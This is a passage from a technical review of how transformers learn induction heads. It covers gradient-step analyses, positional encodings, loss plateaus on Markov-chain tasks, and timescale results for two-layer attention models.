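To apply the lemmas to the induction circuit, Bietti and colleagues simplify the task. Each sequence has a single trigger token, which occurs exactly twice, once at a random position and once at the final position T. The model must predict y, the token that followed the trigger's first occurrence. The trigger, y and the remaining tokens are all uniformly random. The matrices O₂, K₂ and K₁ start at zero, and each gets one gradient step on the population loss, in that order.

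At the first step both layers attend uniformly, so the second layer passes on an average in which every token of the sequence has weight 1/T. If the answer is k, the position after the first trigger is certain to hold k. The other positions look the same on average whatever the answer is, so they cancel. This leaves (1/T)R₂(w(k) − w̄), and the step on O₂ links each attended token to its own output vector with strength η/(ST). The step also stores some unwanted pairs, because the uniform first layer has mixed copies of k into all later positions. Predictions are still near chance at this stage, because the average gives the answer the same weight as every other token in the sequence.

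Once O₂ has the right pairs, attending to a position that holds y raises the probability of y. The gradient on K₂ therefore depends on how the first-layer copies at that position differ from those elsewhere. Since first-layer attention is still uniform, position t holds a copy of each earlier token with weight 1/t. If the answer is at position 128 of 256, the trigger's copy has a weight of 1/128, or 0.0078, there. Its average weight over the whole sequence is only 0.0028, because it is zero before the trigger appears and shrinks afterwards. This difference of 0.005 is enough for K₂ to link the trigger, as the attending token, with its own copy.

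The surplus is of order 1/T, but the proof bounds the error terms only by a multiple of T/S. It therefore guarantees that the surplus dominates only when the vocabulary size S is much larger than T², which is about 65,000 for 256-token sequences. Bietti and colleagues call this bound crude and expect that a finer argument could improve it.

The model still predicts almost at random after the second step. Every position from the first trigger onwards holds some share of the trigger's copy, so the final token attends to all of them. Changing the first layer can fix this. If position t attends more to position s, and s holds the trigger, then t receives more attention from the final token. That improves the prediction only if t holds the answer. The answer stands immediately after the trigger, so s = t − 1 is the only pair for which this happens systematically. For other pairs it is a coincidence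 with a probability of about 1/S. One step on K₁ gives, for s ≤ t,

pₜᵀK₁pₛ ≈ C · (1/t) · P(t − 1) · (1[s = t − 1] − 1/t)

where P(t − 1) is the probability that the first trigger stands at position t − 1, and 1[s = t − 1] is 1 for the previous position and 0 otherwise. The formula leaves out an error that shrinks as the vocabulary grows. The result is the previous-token memory, with a strength that varies by position, and it favours the same pair as the mutual-information score does in a Markov chain.

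K₁ is learned last because the constant C contains the product αα′, where α is the strength of the pairs in O₂ and α′ is the strength of those in K₂. If either is zero, K₁ receives no gradient, because changing first-layer attention has no effect on the prediction. The gradient on K₂ contains only α, and the gradient on O₂ contains neither. Nichani and colleagues in effect start after the first two steps, because they fix the output block and give the second layer a tiny but correct comparison.

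### Tests with frozen layers

Bietti and colleagues first trained ordinary transformers, with one attention head per layer and MLPs, on their 65-character Shakespeare data, using 256-position sequences and 128-dimensional embeddings. When every sequence had the same triggers, the two-layer model was over 99% accurate, compared with about 55% for the one-layer model. Its accuracy was still 95% when each sequence had its own triggers. With fixed triggers, the second-layer head responded only to those triggers, as expected if K₂ stores pairs only for them. With random triggers, it responded to every repeated character, and the model then had to select between the retrieved character and the one suggested by the ordinary bigrams.

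To test the order of learning, they switched to the simplified model, in which only K₁, K₂ and O₂ change, and froze some of the three until iteration 300. Each batch contained 512 fresh sequences with five random triggers, and the loss counted only the predictable followers. For each matrix they tracked recall, the share of stored inputs whose correct partner gets the highest score.

Training the key matrices achieved nothing while O₂ was frozen. O₂ learned the correct pairs on its own under near-uniform attention, but accuracy stayed poor until the key matrices were learned too. This strongly supports the first part of the predicted order. The evidence for the order of K₂ and K₁ is weaker. K₂ was easier to learn with K₁ frozen than K₁ was with K₂ frozen, but training them together seemed to work better than either order, possibly because each improves the other's gradient.

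K₁ also learned the pairs for the first 64 positions much faster than those for later ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the previous-token head only has to work at the first appearance of each trigger, which is usually early, so most of the gradient goes to early positions. This is plausible, because if characters were independent, a character that makes up 5% of the text would appear within the first 64 positions 96% of the time. The formula for K₁ includes this effect through P(t − 1), and its factor 1/t favours early positions further. Even if the first trigger were equally likely to be at any position, the score at position 20 would be more than nine times the score at position 200.

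### Relative positions

Large language models can use patterns from anywhere in a long context, so a weak score at late positions doesn't match their behavior well. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2025, first released in December 2024), Wang and Sato trace the problem to absolute positional embeddings. K₁ has a separate pair for each position, and only sequences whose first trigger is at position 199 strengthen the pair for position 200.

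They give the attended token a vector rₖ that depends only on its lag k, and leave positions out of the attending token altogether. The previous-token memory becomes

K₁ = Σ w(a)r₁ᵀ, summed over tokens a

so that each token, when it attends, looks one position back. Wang and Sato then repeat the three gradient steps. The first two hardly change. In the third, the score for lag 1 is proportional to

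Σₜ P(t − 1)/t

plus small corrections. This is a sum over all positions, so evidence from early triggers also trains the head for late ones, and the score is the same everywhere in the sequence.

However, the memory now has a separate pair for each token, so only sequences whose answer is a contribute to the pair for a. This divides the score by the vocabulary size. (Wang and Sato's gradient contains this factor, but their final formula omits it.) With 65 tokens, 256 positions, equal learning rates and a first trigger that is equally likely to be at any position, the relative score matches the absolute one at about position 13 and is about 14 times as large at position 200. The pairs for rare tokens would presumably also be learned more slowly than those for common ones. Wang and Sato note that a token never seen in training has no stored pair, so the head fails on it, whereas absolute embeddings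 still work. Relative encoding need not have this weakness, since the first layer of Chen and colleagues has one trained number per lag and treats all tokens alike.

In experiments with sequences of length 256, the relative model stored over 90% of the desired pairs. The absolute model failed on most positions beyond 128, although it had trained on them. Wang and Sato also trained both models at length 128 and tested them at 256:

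| Encoding | Accuracy, first 128 positions | Accuracy, all 256 | Previous-token attention score, first 128 | Same score, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 82.8% | 79.3% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Relative | 87.3% | 89.7% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The absolute model's attention to the previous token collapsed beyond position 128 because K₁ contains no pairs for those positions. Its accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points, probably because most triggers had already appeared in the first half of the sequence. Absolute models lose more accuracy on a task that needs the previous token at late positions. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) describes a single head trained to copy the token a fixed number of positions back. With rotary encoding, which rotates the attending and attended vectors so that position affects their score only through the lag, accuracy stayed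 nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths. With learned absolute embeddings, it dropped almost to chance as soon as the sequence was longer than any in training.

Attention can find the previous token without positional embeddings. Wang and Sato construct a three-layer model whose first layer computes each token's position from a start marker. The second layer then gives every token a score proportional to its position and allows attention only to strictly earlier tokens, so the previous token receives the most attention. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them.

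### Real embeddings, more steps and finite data

Frozen random embeddings are probably the least worrying simplification, at least on this task. When Bietti and colleagues trained all the parameters, including the embeddings, and added layer normalization and a nonlinear MLP, the recall curves looked similar. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head accounted for most of the previous-token attention. Natural language may be harder, since words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, and a linear memory would partly mix up the associations it stores for them. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) extends the study of leading gradient terms to models trained on real text.

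The single step per matrix is a bigger idealization. The calculation is accurate only while the scores are close to zero, but attention needs a large step to become sharp. The three steps therefore show the direction in which each matrix first moves, but not how it changes through the rest of training or how long training takes. The derivation also simplifies the problem by using only the first-layer copies as keys for K₂ and by letting only positions affect the first-layer scores for K₁. Merging the query and key matrices seems less important. A rough calculation by Bietti and colleagues suggests that one step on each of two separate, randomly initialized matrices stores the same pairs, provided the head is wide enough.

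Unlimited data matters because averaging is what removes the irrelevant parts of the input. For O₂, a handful of batches sufficed in practice: Bietti and colleagues could recover useful pairs from tens of thousands of tokens, more easily in higher dimensions. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, work out the requirements for a related one-layer task. The model has to find one marked token among L random ones and recall the label that belongs to it. Training takes three steps on N sequences: one on the value matrix, one on the attention matrix and another on the value matrix. Without an MLP, the steps succeed if, up to logarithmic factors,

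d² ≥ max(S, S^(2/3) L^(8/3) / N^(4/3))

The first term is the space needed to store S pairs. The second term dominates in long sequences, where more data can make up for fewer dimensions. If L is about as large as S and N is only slightly larger, d must also be about as large as S, so random embeddings save no space over one-hot vectors. Increasing N to S^1.5 lowers the required d² from order S² to order S^(4/3). In simulations, the measured exponent fell from 2.02 to 1.42. Longer training with Adam, over several passes through the data, improved capacity further, so the exact exponents are specific to the three-step procedure.

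This result is progress on the upper half of the circuit, but it does not extend to the previous-token head. Vural and colleagues assume that head is already in place, and their marker stands in for its output.

The choice of training sequences can also prevent the circuit from forming. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses the early phase of training on a similar copying task, with both unlimited and finite data. The model learns an induction head if the distance between occurrences of the trigger varies enough; otherwise it learns a positional shortcut, which typically fails when the test distribution differs. Bietti and colleagues place the first trigger at random, which probably favours learning the induction head.

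Neither Bietti and colleagues nor Wang and Sato analyze rotary encoding, which many current language models use. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) criticizes earlier work on induction heads for neglecting rotary encoding's contribution. Wang and Sato's lag vectors are fixed and random, so vectors for neighbouring lags are almost orthogonal. Rotary encoding gives neighbouring lags similar rotations in the slowly rotating coordinates, so a head must separate lag 1 from lag 2 mainly through the fast ones. Training should still pool evidence across positions, since this requires only that the score depend on the lag, but the strength of the learned score may differ.

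## Why learning stalls at token frequencies before it finds the previous token

Bietti and colleagues explained the order in which the parts of the induction circuit form, but their calculation takes only one step per matrix, so it can't show a delay before a part forms. In training, the loss can stay almost flat for a long time before the previous-token head appears. Edelman and colleagues studied this plateau on the in-context Markov chain task and found that during it the network predicts the next token from how often each token has appeared in the sequence so far.

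### Three ways to guess the next token

Edelman and colleagues illustrate the possible strategies with the sequence 1 0 1 1 2 0 2 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 2. The next token could be 0, 1 or 2:

| Strategy | Rule | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Ignore the sequence | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Frequency (unigram) | Share of each token so far | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Bigram | Count what followed earlier 2s, adding one to each count | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

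To find out which strategy a network follows, they compare its predictions with each strategy's at the last position of fresh test sequences. They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)), where q is the strategy's prediction and p the network's. It is zero only if the two are identical. In the example, if a network predicted exactly the token frequencies, the divergence would be 0 for the frequency strategy, 0.14 for the uniform one and 0.12 for the bigram one.

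The networks had two attention-only layers with one head each and were trained on sequences of 100 tokens. At the start, their predictions were uniform. The loss then dropped quickly and plateaued, and throughout the plateau the predictions nearly matched those of the frequency strategy. When the loss dropped a second time, the predictions moved away from the frequency strategy and toward the bigram strategy. By then the two layers had formed the induction circuit. Ten runs with different random seeds all went through these stages, though the second drop came at slightly different times.

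A one-layer network never got noticeably beyond token frequencies, even with about eight times as much training. With eight possible tokens instead of three, the frequency stage was visible only in longer sequences of 200 tokens. A random chain's long-run frequencies become more even as the number of possible tokens grows, so predicting from them becomes harder to distinguish from guessing uniformly. Learning still plateaued at both lengths, so a plateau can occur even when predicting from frequencies is not much better than guessing uniformly.

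### A model with one number per lag

To explain the stages, Edelman and colleagues reduce the network to two sets of weights: a number vₖ for each lag k, and a matrix W that compares tokens. If x is the current token and tᵢ the token at position i, the score for y as the next token is

f(y) = Σᵢ 1[tᵢ = y] · Σₖ vₖ W(x, tᵢ₋ₖ)

Each position contributes to the prediction of the token it holds. The size of that contribution depends on how well the tokens at or before the position match the current token, with the lags weighted by v. This model is close to the reduced model of Nichani and colleagues, except that its first layer attends by lag alone and its second layer has no softmax.

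Edelman and colleagues show that the model can express both strategies:

- **Bigrams.** Set v₁ = 1 and all other lags to zero, and let W be the identity matrix. Only positions whose previous token equals x can vote, so f(y) counts how often y has followed x. In the example, the scores for 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 1 and 0.
- **Frequencies.** Set v₀ = 1 and all other lags to zero, and fill W with ones. Every position then has one vote, and the scores are 3, 9 and 3.

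The work exists in two versions with different proofs. In the February 2024 preprint, the numbers vₖ enter the formula directly, as above. In the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they first pass through a softmax over the available lags, as in a real attention head. With the softmax, the frequency strategy needs no preference for lag 0, because equal lag scores produce the same count.

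### The first two gradient steps

In the preprint, all entries of v and W start at the same small value c. Edelman and colleagues use a margin loss, which penalises a wrong token unless its score is at least a fixed margin below that of the right one. They make the margin so large that every wrong token is penalised, so a gradient step raises the right token's score relative to the average.

They consider chains with two states and uniformly random transition probabilities. With μ and π again standing for long-run frequencies and transition probabilities, let q(x) = Σ π(y | x)μ(y) be the probability that the successor of x matches a token drawn at random from a long sequence. For sequences of length T and learning rate η, the first step changes the weights by these amounts, to leading order:

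W(x, z) rises by cη · (T + 1)(T + 2)/6 · E[μ(x)μ(z)(q(x) − ½)]

vₖ rises by cη · (T − k)(T − k + 1)/(2T) · E[μ(1)² + μ(2)² − ½]

The expectation in the first line is 0.045 on the diagonal, where z = x, and 0.011 elsewhere. The second layer therefore moves towards the identity matrix, with the diagonal growing about four times as fast as the rest. Token frequencies cause this, rather than transitions. In a chain where one token makes up 90% of the sequence, guessing by frequency works well. The current token is then usually the common one, and so are most of the tokens it could match.

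This gradient does not single out the previous token, because the expectation in the second line is 0.114 for every lag and the factor in front of it depends only on how often a lag is available. In a sequence of T = 100 tokens, every position has a token at lag 0, but only half have one at lag 50. The push is therefore largest for the current token and decays quadratically with the lag. The difference is small at short lags, and for T = 100 the push at lag 1 is 98% as large as at lag 0.

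The two layers also change at different speeds. With c = 0.02, η = 0.03 and T = 100, the leading terms raise the diagonal of W from 0.02 to about 0.067 and its other entries to about 0.032, while v₀ and v₁ reach only about 0.023.

At the second step, the diagonal of W makes the lags distinguishable. Attending k positions back now helps if the pair (tᵢ₋ₖ, tᵢ) resembles a real transition from the current token. Apart from the availability factor, the diagonal contributes 0.102 to the push on lag 0, 0.125 to lag 1 and 0.089 to lag 2. (The preprint has the wrong sign on one of the two terms for lag 1, but its conclusion is right.) For long sequences, the entry of v for lag 1 becomes the largest.

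The published proof by Edelman and colleagues reaches the same result under more realistic conditions, with all weights starting at zero and the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The first step again gives W a diagonal bias, but it doesn't change v, because v has no gradient while W is zero. The softmax also removes the part of the second push that all lags share. This leaves 0.011 for lag 0, 0.034 for lag 1 and −0.002 for lag 2, which makes lag 1's lead much clearer. So the preprint's initial push towards the current token seems to come from leaving out the softmax, and is probably not essential to the plateau.

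With a large enough second step, the model learns a mixture of the two strategies. For random two-state chains, a position's vote counts about four times as much if its previous token matches the current token. For example, if both states of a chain repeat with probability 0.8, repetition gets 68% of the votes, compared with 50% under the frequency strategy.

### From two steps to a plateau

The published model shows how a plateau can arise, although its two gradient steps are not themselves a plateau. If all entries of W are equal, every position has the same vote whatever the lag scores v are, because the first-layer weights always sum to 1. The model then predicts by token frequency, and changing v does not change the loss.

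A correct second layer doesn't help much on its own either. While the first layer still attends uniformly, each position holds a mixture of all earlier tokens in roughly their long-run proportions. Comparing this mixture with the current token gives nearly the same result at every position, so the prediction again follows token frequencies.

The loss therefore improves substantially only when both parts are in place. The softmax delays the first layer further because the gradient on a score is proportional to its current attention weight. The score for lag 1 grows slowly at first and then accelerates, which would look like a long stall in the loss followed by a sudden drop.

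Edelman and colleagues also find that, in their proof, a step size of order 1/T is enough to train the second layer, but the lag scores in the first layer need one of order 1. With a single learning rate for all weights, the second layer should therefore be trained long before the first. They suspect that this coupling between the layers at least partly causes the plateau in real transformers.

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, approach the plateau through the shape of the loss function. They criticise the earlier analysis for covering only the start of training on two-state chains, and ask instead what the gradient is once a network predicts by frequency. Such a network predicts μ(y) after every token, although the true probability is π(y | x). Its error averages out over the current token:

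Σₓ μ(x) [μ(y) − π(y | x)] = 0

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss multiplies this error by the change in log-probability that a small change in a weight would cause. If that change in log-probability is the same for every current token, the product also averages to zero. Varre and colleagues construct a two-layer network where this happens. Its first-layer heads output zero, and its second layer has no entries for comparing previous tokens, so a small change to either part alone does not reduce the loss.

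The frequency solution is thus a near-stationary point, where the gradient almost vanishes although a better solution exists. The result holds for any vocabulary size and extends to chains in which a token depends on several earlier ones, but it is exact only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. It also does not cover how long training stays near such a point or how it escapes. Varre and colleagues mention the curvature of the loss and the randomness of the batches as possible means of escape.

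Other tasks may have similar plateaus. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that transformers have often learned a partial solution during the plateau, but not yet the best attention pattern.

### Training without useful frequencies

The frequency solution could be a necessary intermediate stage, or it could hold training back. To find out which, Edelman and colleagues changed the training data but still tested on the original mix of chains. They used doubly stochastic chains, in which each column of the transition table sums to 1, as each row does. All tokens are then equally common in the long run, so counting them is no better than guessing uniformly, but the previous token is still informative.

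Networks trained only on chains with equal long-run token frequencies learned the bigram strategy much faster and skipped the frequency plateau. They also did well on ordinary chains, where those frequencies are unequal. In the preprint, Edelman and colleagues gradually varied how useful the frequencies were in two-state chains and found that the less useful they were, the faster the networks learned.

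In a second, more telling comparison, Edelman and colleagues trained two groups of networks on the same doubly stochastic sequences. The second group also received sequences in which each token is independent of the previous one, so that token frequencies are the best possible guide. These made up 25% of its mixture. The second group took longer to form the induction circuit, even though it had only gained data. Its final loss was slightly lower, perhaps because the extra sequences resemble part of the test data. The comparison used ten random seeds and chains with four states.

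This is good evidence that useful frequencies delay the circuit in these networks, but it is less clear that the minimal model explains why. In that model, frequencies give the second layer its initial diagonal bias. With symmetric two-state chains, where frequencies are useless, the leading term of the push towards the diagonal disappears. Only the diagonal still grows, but the push is smaller by roughly a factor of the sequence length. On this account, removing useful frequencies makes the signal cleaner but also weaker, and the two-step calculation does not establish which effect is larger. Part of the delay could also come from the optimiser. The transformers were trained with AdamW, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so large gradients from the extra sequences could shrink the steps towards the bigram solution.

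### Why odd lags grow together

Unexpectedly for Edelman and colleagues, the calculation also implies that the first layer should favour all odd lags over even ones on the way to the bigram solution, even though only lag 1 is useful in the end.

For a known two-state chain, the score that Nichani and colleagues derived is r^(k+1) at lag k, where r is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix. The training data contain many chains, so the score has to be averaged over r. With uniformly random transition probabilities, r is distributed symmetrically about zero, so its odd powers average to zero. The average score is therefore zero at every even lag, and 2/((k + 2)(k + 3)) at every odd lag k.

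The minimal model weights the chains differently. If u and w are the two switching probabilities, the push on lag k in the published version is proportional to the average of

uw(u + w − 4uw)/(u + w)³ · r^k, with r = 1 − u − w

Edelman and colleagues evaluate this for lags 0 to 2, and the remaining values follow from the same formula:

| Lag | Average of r^(k+1) | Push in the minimal model |
|---|---|---|
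| 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.002 |
| 3 | 1/15 ≈ 0.067 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.001 |
| 5 | 1/28 ≈ 0.036 | 0.007 |

From lag 2 onwards, the values at even lags are close to zero, though no longer exactly zero. If both tokens are equally common in every chain, the two formulas differ only by a factor of ¼.

The pattern arises because some chains tend to repeat their state and others tend to switch. Neighbouring tokens usually match in a repeating chain and differ in a switching one. Tokens two positions apart usually match in both, so they are a fairly good example of a transition in a repeating chain but a misleading one in a switching chain, and the contributions from the two kinds of chain cancel out. Tokens three apart usually match in a repeating chain and differ in a switching one, as neighbours do, so their contributions add up.

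Edelman and colleagues then found the pattern in trained transformers. In a run with two possible tokens, the first layer's position scores alternated at short lags after 64,000 sequences, shortly before the second drop in the loss. These scores were at most a few hundredths, compared with about 1 for the previous token at the end of training, so first-layer attention was still close to uniform. The alternation was an early trace of the gradient rather than a working attention pattern.

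This is probably the strongest evidence for the minimal model, since alternating lags do not help with the task and the more general idea that simple solutions come first would not predict them. However, Edelman and colleagues show the pattern only in plots and do not compare its size with the predicted ratios, such as 0.4 between lags 3 and 1. The published version also presents the pattern more cautiously, as an observation that a careful analysis of the second step should recover, and the table does recover it for two states.

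### How far the proof reaches

The preprint's minimal model spends much less time, if any, at the frequency solution than the transformer does, which is an important mismatch. The published model goes through two clear stages. Its lag scores pass through a softmax and start at zero, which should lengthen the stall for the reasons above. But its learning rate was also lower, 0.0003 instead of 0.002, so comparing the two models does not isolate the cause. Both models merge the query and key matrices into W, which removes another possible cause of delay.

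The preprint proves that two steps lead to the bigram solution only with a curriculum, a planned change in the training data that real training doesn't have. The first step uses random two-state chains. The second uses symmetric chains that are almost random, with r close to zero, and weight decay strong enough to erase the previous weights. The odd-lag formula shows why this works. With the original chains, the signal at lag 3 is 40% of the signal at lag 1. If r is instead uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, it is only 2.4%, so almost all of the signal is at lag 1.

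The published proof needs neither the curriculum nor the margin loss. It covers random two-state chains, and it covers any fixed number of states if the data mix doubly stochastic chains with chains whose tokens are independent. In that mixture, the independent chains provide essentially all of the gradient in the first step, and the doubly stochastic chains provide all of it in the second. The proof does not cover random three-state chains, which Edelman and colleagues used in many of their experiments. It also uses a different step size for each step, whereas the transformers trained for more than a thousand steps with 64 sequences per step, so it cannot predict how long a plateau lasts.

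Both versions assume an unlimited supply of new chains. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on between 1 and 10,000 fixed chains with 30 states each. With few chains, the networks memorised the transition tables and their attention stayed uniform over the whole context. The induction pattern appeared only when both the number of chains and the width of the network were large enough; networks of width 32 or less failed even with many chains. But a single chain was enough if Lepage and colleagues randomly relabelled its states for every sequence. The network could not rely on a memorised table, and it did about as well as with a new chain for every sequence.

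## Training all the weights at once, and how long it takes

Most of the proofs so far train one matrix at a time, in an order the researchers choose. They leave open whether the same circuit forms when every weight changes at once and how long that takes. Muşat and colleagues come closest to answering both questions, for a lookup task simple enough to solve almost completely.

### From thousands of weights to nineteen numbers

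A sequence in their task consists of N pairs, each an item followed by its label, and then one of the items again as a query, so its length is L = 2N + 1. The model must output the query's label. Items and labels are random vectors with D entries, drawn afresh for every sequence, so there is nothing about particular tokens to memorise. Each item also carries a random position vector p, and its label carries Mp, where M is a fixed matrix that swaps the two halves of a vector. The first layer therefore cannot learn a table of positions and can only learn M, which connects each label to the item just before it.

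The model is a two-layer disentangled transformer with merged query-key matrices and no value matrices. It has 28D² weights, or 28,672 for D = 32. Muşat and colleagues prove that 19 numbers describe all these weights throughout training, whatever D and N are. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that training uses the population loss, and that rotating the data vectors doesn't change their distribution.

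This last symmetry means that rotating or reflecting every item and label by the same matrix E leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the average gradient is unchanged too. Tracing E through the network shows that it turns a token-token block G of the gradient into EᵀGE, so G = EᵀGE for every rotation or reflection E. Flipping the sign of one coordinate forces the off-diagonal entries of G to be zero, and swapping two coordinates forces the diagonal entries to be equal, so G is a multiple of the identity. For a block that links tokens to positions, flipping the sign of every position vector while leaving the tokens alone gives G = −G, so the block is zero. The position-position blocks must respect the swap M, which makes them a combination of the identity and M. Zero weights have this form and every gradient step preserves it, so weights that start at zero keep it throughout training.

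This closes part of a gap in the work of Nichani and colleagues, who set the unused blocks of the first layer to zero in advance. Here the two mixed blocks stay at zero during training without being fixed there. The symmetry still allows the first layer to match identical tokens or identical positions, and only experiments show that it hardly does so.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* extends the argument to any number of layers and heads, and to a family of tasks that includes chained lookups and in-context n-grams. It uses relabelling of the tokens instead of rotation. For two layers with one head each, and no fixed associations between tokens, there are again 3 + 12 + 4 = 19 allowed directions. With eight heads per layer there are 2,049, so the description is still small compared with the network but no longer simple. The theorem guarantees only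 that a network that starts in the subspace spanned by these directions stays there. Randomly initialised networks start outside it, and the evidence that they move towards it is experimental.

### Three numbers and their equations

In runs that trained all the weights, with 16 pairs and D = 32, only three of the 19 numbers grew large:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it, which is the previous-token head.
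- β makes the query attend to positions whose copied item matches it.
- γ passes the attended label to the output.

The loss dropped as these three grew. Muşat and colleagues then trained the three alone, with the other 16 held at zero. The curves looked nearly the same, but the loss dropped slightly earlier. The rest of the network therefore seems to contribute nothing to forming the circuit, at least on this task.

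To get exact equations, they add some assumptions. All the data vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the query always repeats the last item, and no position may attend to itself. The last label then gives its own item the first-layer weight

A = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2)

and the query's second-layer score is βA for the correct label and zero everywhere else. With s = e^(βA) and r = s + 2N − 1, the correct label receives a weight of s/r. For squared error, gradient flow follows

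dγ/dt = 2s/r − 2γ(s² + 2N − 1)/r²

dβ/dt = 2(2N − 1)sA · [γ/r² − γ²(s − 1)/r³]

dα/dt = β(1 − A) · dβ/dt

All three numbers start at zero, where only γ has a nonzero gradient. The untrained attention layers return the average of everything in the context, in which the correct label has weight 1/(2N). Increasing γ makes the model output that average, much as networks trained on Markov chains first predict token frequencies. For large N the first equation reduces to dγ/dt = (1 − γ)/N, so γ reaches ½ after about 0.69N units of time. Increasing γ lowers the loss only slightly, from 1 to 0.995 with 100 pairs.

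Once γ is close to 1, the second equation becomes dβ/dt ≈ e^α/(2N²). One factor of 1/N comes from the second layer's near-uniform attention. The other comes from the first layer, which copies the right item to the right label with a weight of about 1/(2N). The third equation then gives α ≈ β²/2. The first layer therefore lags behind the second, but its growth speeds up the second layer's growth through the factor e^α, and eventually both grow faster and faster.

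### How long it takes

Muşat and colleagues say that a number has emerged when it passes ½. They prove that γ always emerges first, then β, then α, after times of order N, N² and N². In terms of length, that is one stage of order L followed by a much longer one of order L². The large-N equations also supply the constants:

| Pairs N | Length L | γ reaches ½ | β reaches ½ | α reaches ½ | Loss collapses |
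|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 101 | 35 | 2,400 | 4,300 | 6,300 |
| 100 | 201 | 69 | 9,600 | 17,100 | 25,100 |
| 200 | 401 | 139 | 38,400 | 68,500 | 100,300 |

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and the values omit corrections of order N. Doubling the length doubles the duration of the first stage and quadruples the duration of the rest.

The last column matters because the previous-token head does not yet work at α = ½. With 100 pairs, the preceding item then gets a weight of only 0.8%, and the loss has barely fallen, to about 0.995. Giving that item half the weight requires α = ln 198, or about 5.3. In the equations, α reaches this value at roughly 2.5N², so the quadratic law holds for the visible drop in the loss as well as for the α = ½ threshold. Training crosses the threshold about two thirds of the way to that point.

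The order matches the one that Bietti and colleagues derived from single steps: the output, then the second layer, then the first. The equations also support their observation that the two key matrices learn better together. If the first layer were stuck at uniform attention, the second could still solve this version of the task, because only the last label holds a copy of the query. But it would take time of order N³, which for 100 pairs is about two million instead of 25,000.

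The experimental support is uneven. The full runs confirm which numbers grow and that the loss drops as they grow. The runs that test the quadratic law train only the three numbers, on orthonormal inputs with the query always last, and use a threshold of 0.1 for α and β. They therefore test the theorem in its own setting, and don't measure how a full transformer scales with context length, even on this task.

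There are also reasons to expect a weaker dependence on context length in language models. The loss in this task counts only the final prediction, after a context of fixed length, whereas a language model also learns from predictions early in each text, where attention has fewer positions to choose from. Words also tend to recur in clusters, which Muşat and colleagues suggest shortens the effective context, though they have not tested this. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that in actual pretraining, a simple equation in context size and batch size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Both accounts include context size, but batch size cannot appear in any result based on the population loss.

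### What a finished first layer hides

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) also derives a plateau time, but a different one. Its tokens are random numbers, and its target combines the token two places before the last, which is a fixed positional rule, with the output of an induction head, weighted in the ratio ρ to 1. The model has six trainable numbers. The only one in the first layer is p, the amount by which the attention score falls for each extra step back.

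Training still happens in stages. The first stage changes only p, which grows without limit, so all first-layer attention ends up on the previous token. This result is limited because the layer has a single slope and no access to the current token. It can give the most weight to the nearest token or the farthest, or average over all of them, but it cannot single out lag 2 or lag 3. The second stage freezes p and trains the other five numbers together, which is an advance over training one matrix at a time.

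In that second stage, the model learns the positional rule in a time that does not grow with L. Then the loss stalls for a time proportional to

(1 + ρ)² · L · log(1/σ) / w²

where σ is the common starting value of the weights and w sets how sharply the target's induction head matches tokens. Raising ρ from 1 to 3 makes the plateau four times as long, and reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles it. The logarithm appears because the query and key weights are separate and so grow exponentially from a small start, whereas the positional slope moves at once. Muşat and colleagues merge the two weights, so their model can leave zero without any help from the starting values.

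The three equations above show another cause of the difference between L and L². If A = 1, as if a perfect previous-token head already existed, the rate for β becomes γe^β/N and the loss collapses in a time of order N. For 100 pairs, this takes fewer than 200 units, compared with 25,000 when both layers learn together. Finishing the first layer in advance thus removes a factor of the context length. A proof that assumes staged training can therefore be right about the final circuit and still badly underestimate how long it takes to form.

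*How Transformers Get Rich* includes one test that trains both layers together, using a standard two-layer transformer on WikiText-2 with contexts of 200 tokens. The loss had a clear plateau. The positional weights grew first, and the query and key weights rose slowly and then roughly exponentially as the loss left the plateau. This fits the proposed separation of time scales. But the measurements add up the weights over all heads and layers, so they don't show that an induction head caused the drop in loss. The plateau also depended on the optimiser. In a 100-dimensional version of the artificial task, plain gradient descent remained on the plateau for the whole run, while Adam escaped after several shorter plateaus.

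The gradient theorem in *What One Cannot, Two Can* leaves the first layer more freedom. The layer has one score per lag, and training has to find the right one, lag 1. The theorem assumes the same conditions on the transition tables as Nichani and colleagues do. The rest of the model is more constrained, because the embeddings and the query, key and value matrices keep hand-picked values. For three possible tokens and T = 100, training changes only 102 of the architecture's 6,132 parameters.

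Assuming that the MLP already works is harmless for first-order chains, because the MLP has nothing to compute and a skip connection delivers the current token. The assumption does matter for the paper's one-head construction for higher-order chains, which the gradient theorem does not cover. More strangely, layer normalisation is left out while the lag scores train and put back for the second stage. The theorem guarantees only that suitable learning rates and step counts exist, so it doesn't predict how long a plateau lasts.

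### When attention has to wait for the output

Theorists who study ordinary feedforward networks often use a different shortcut. They take one gradient step on the early layer, then train the output layer to convergence. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves that the analogous method fails for attention on a very simple task.

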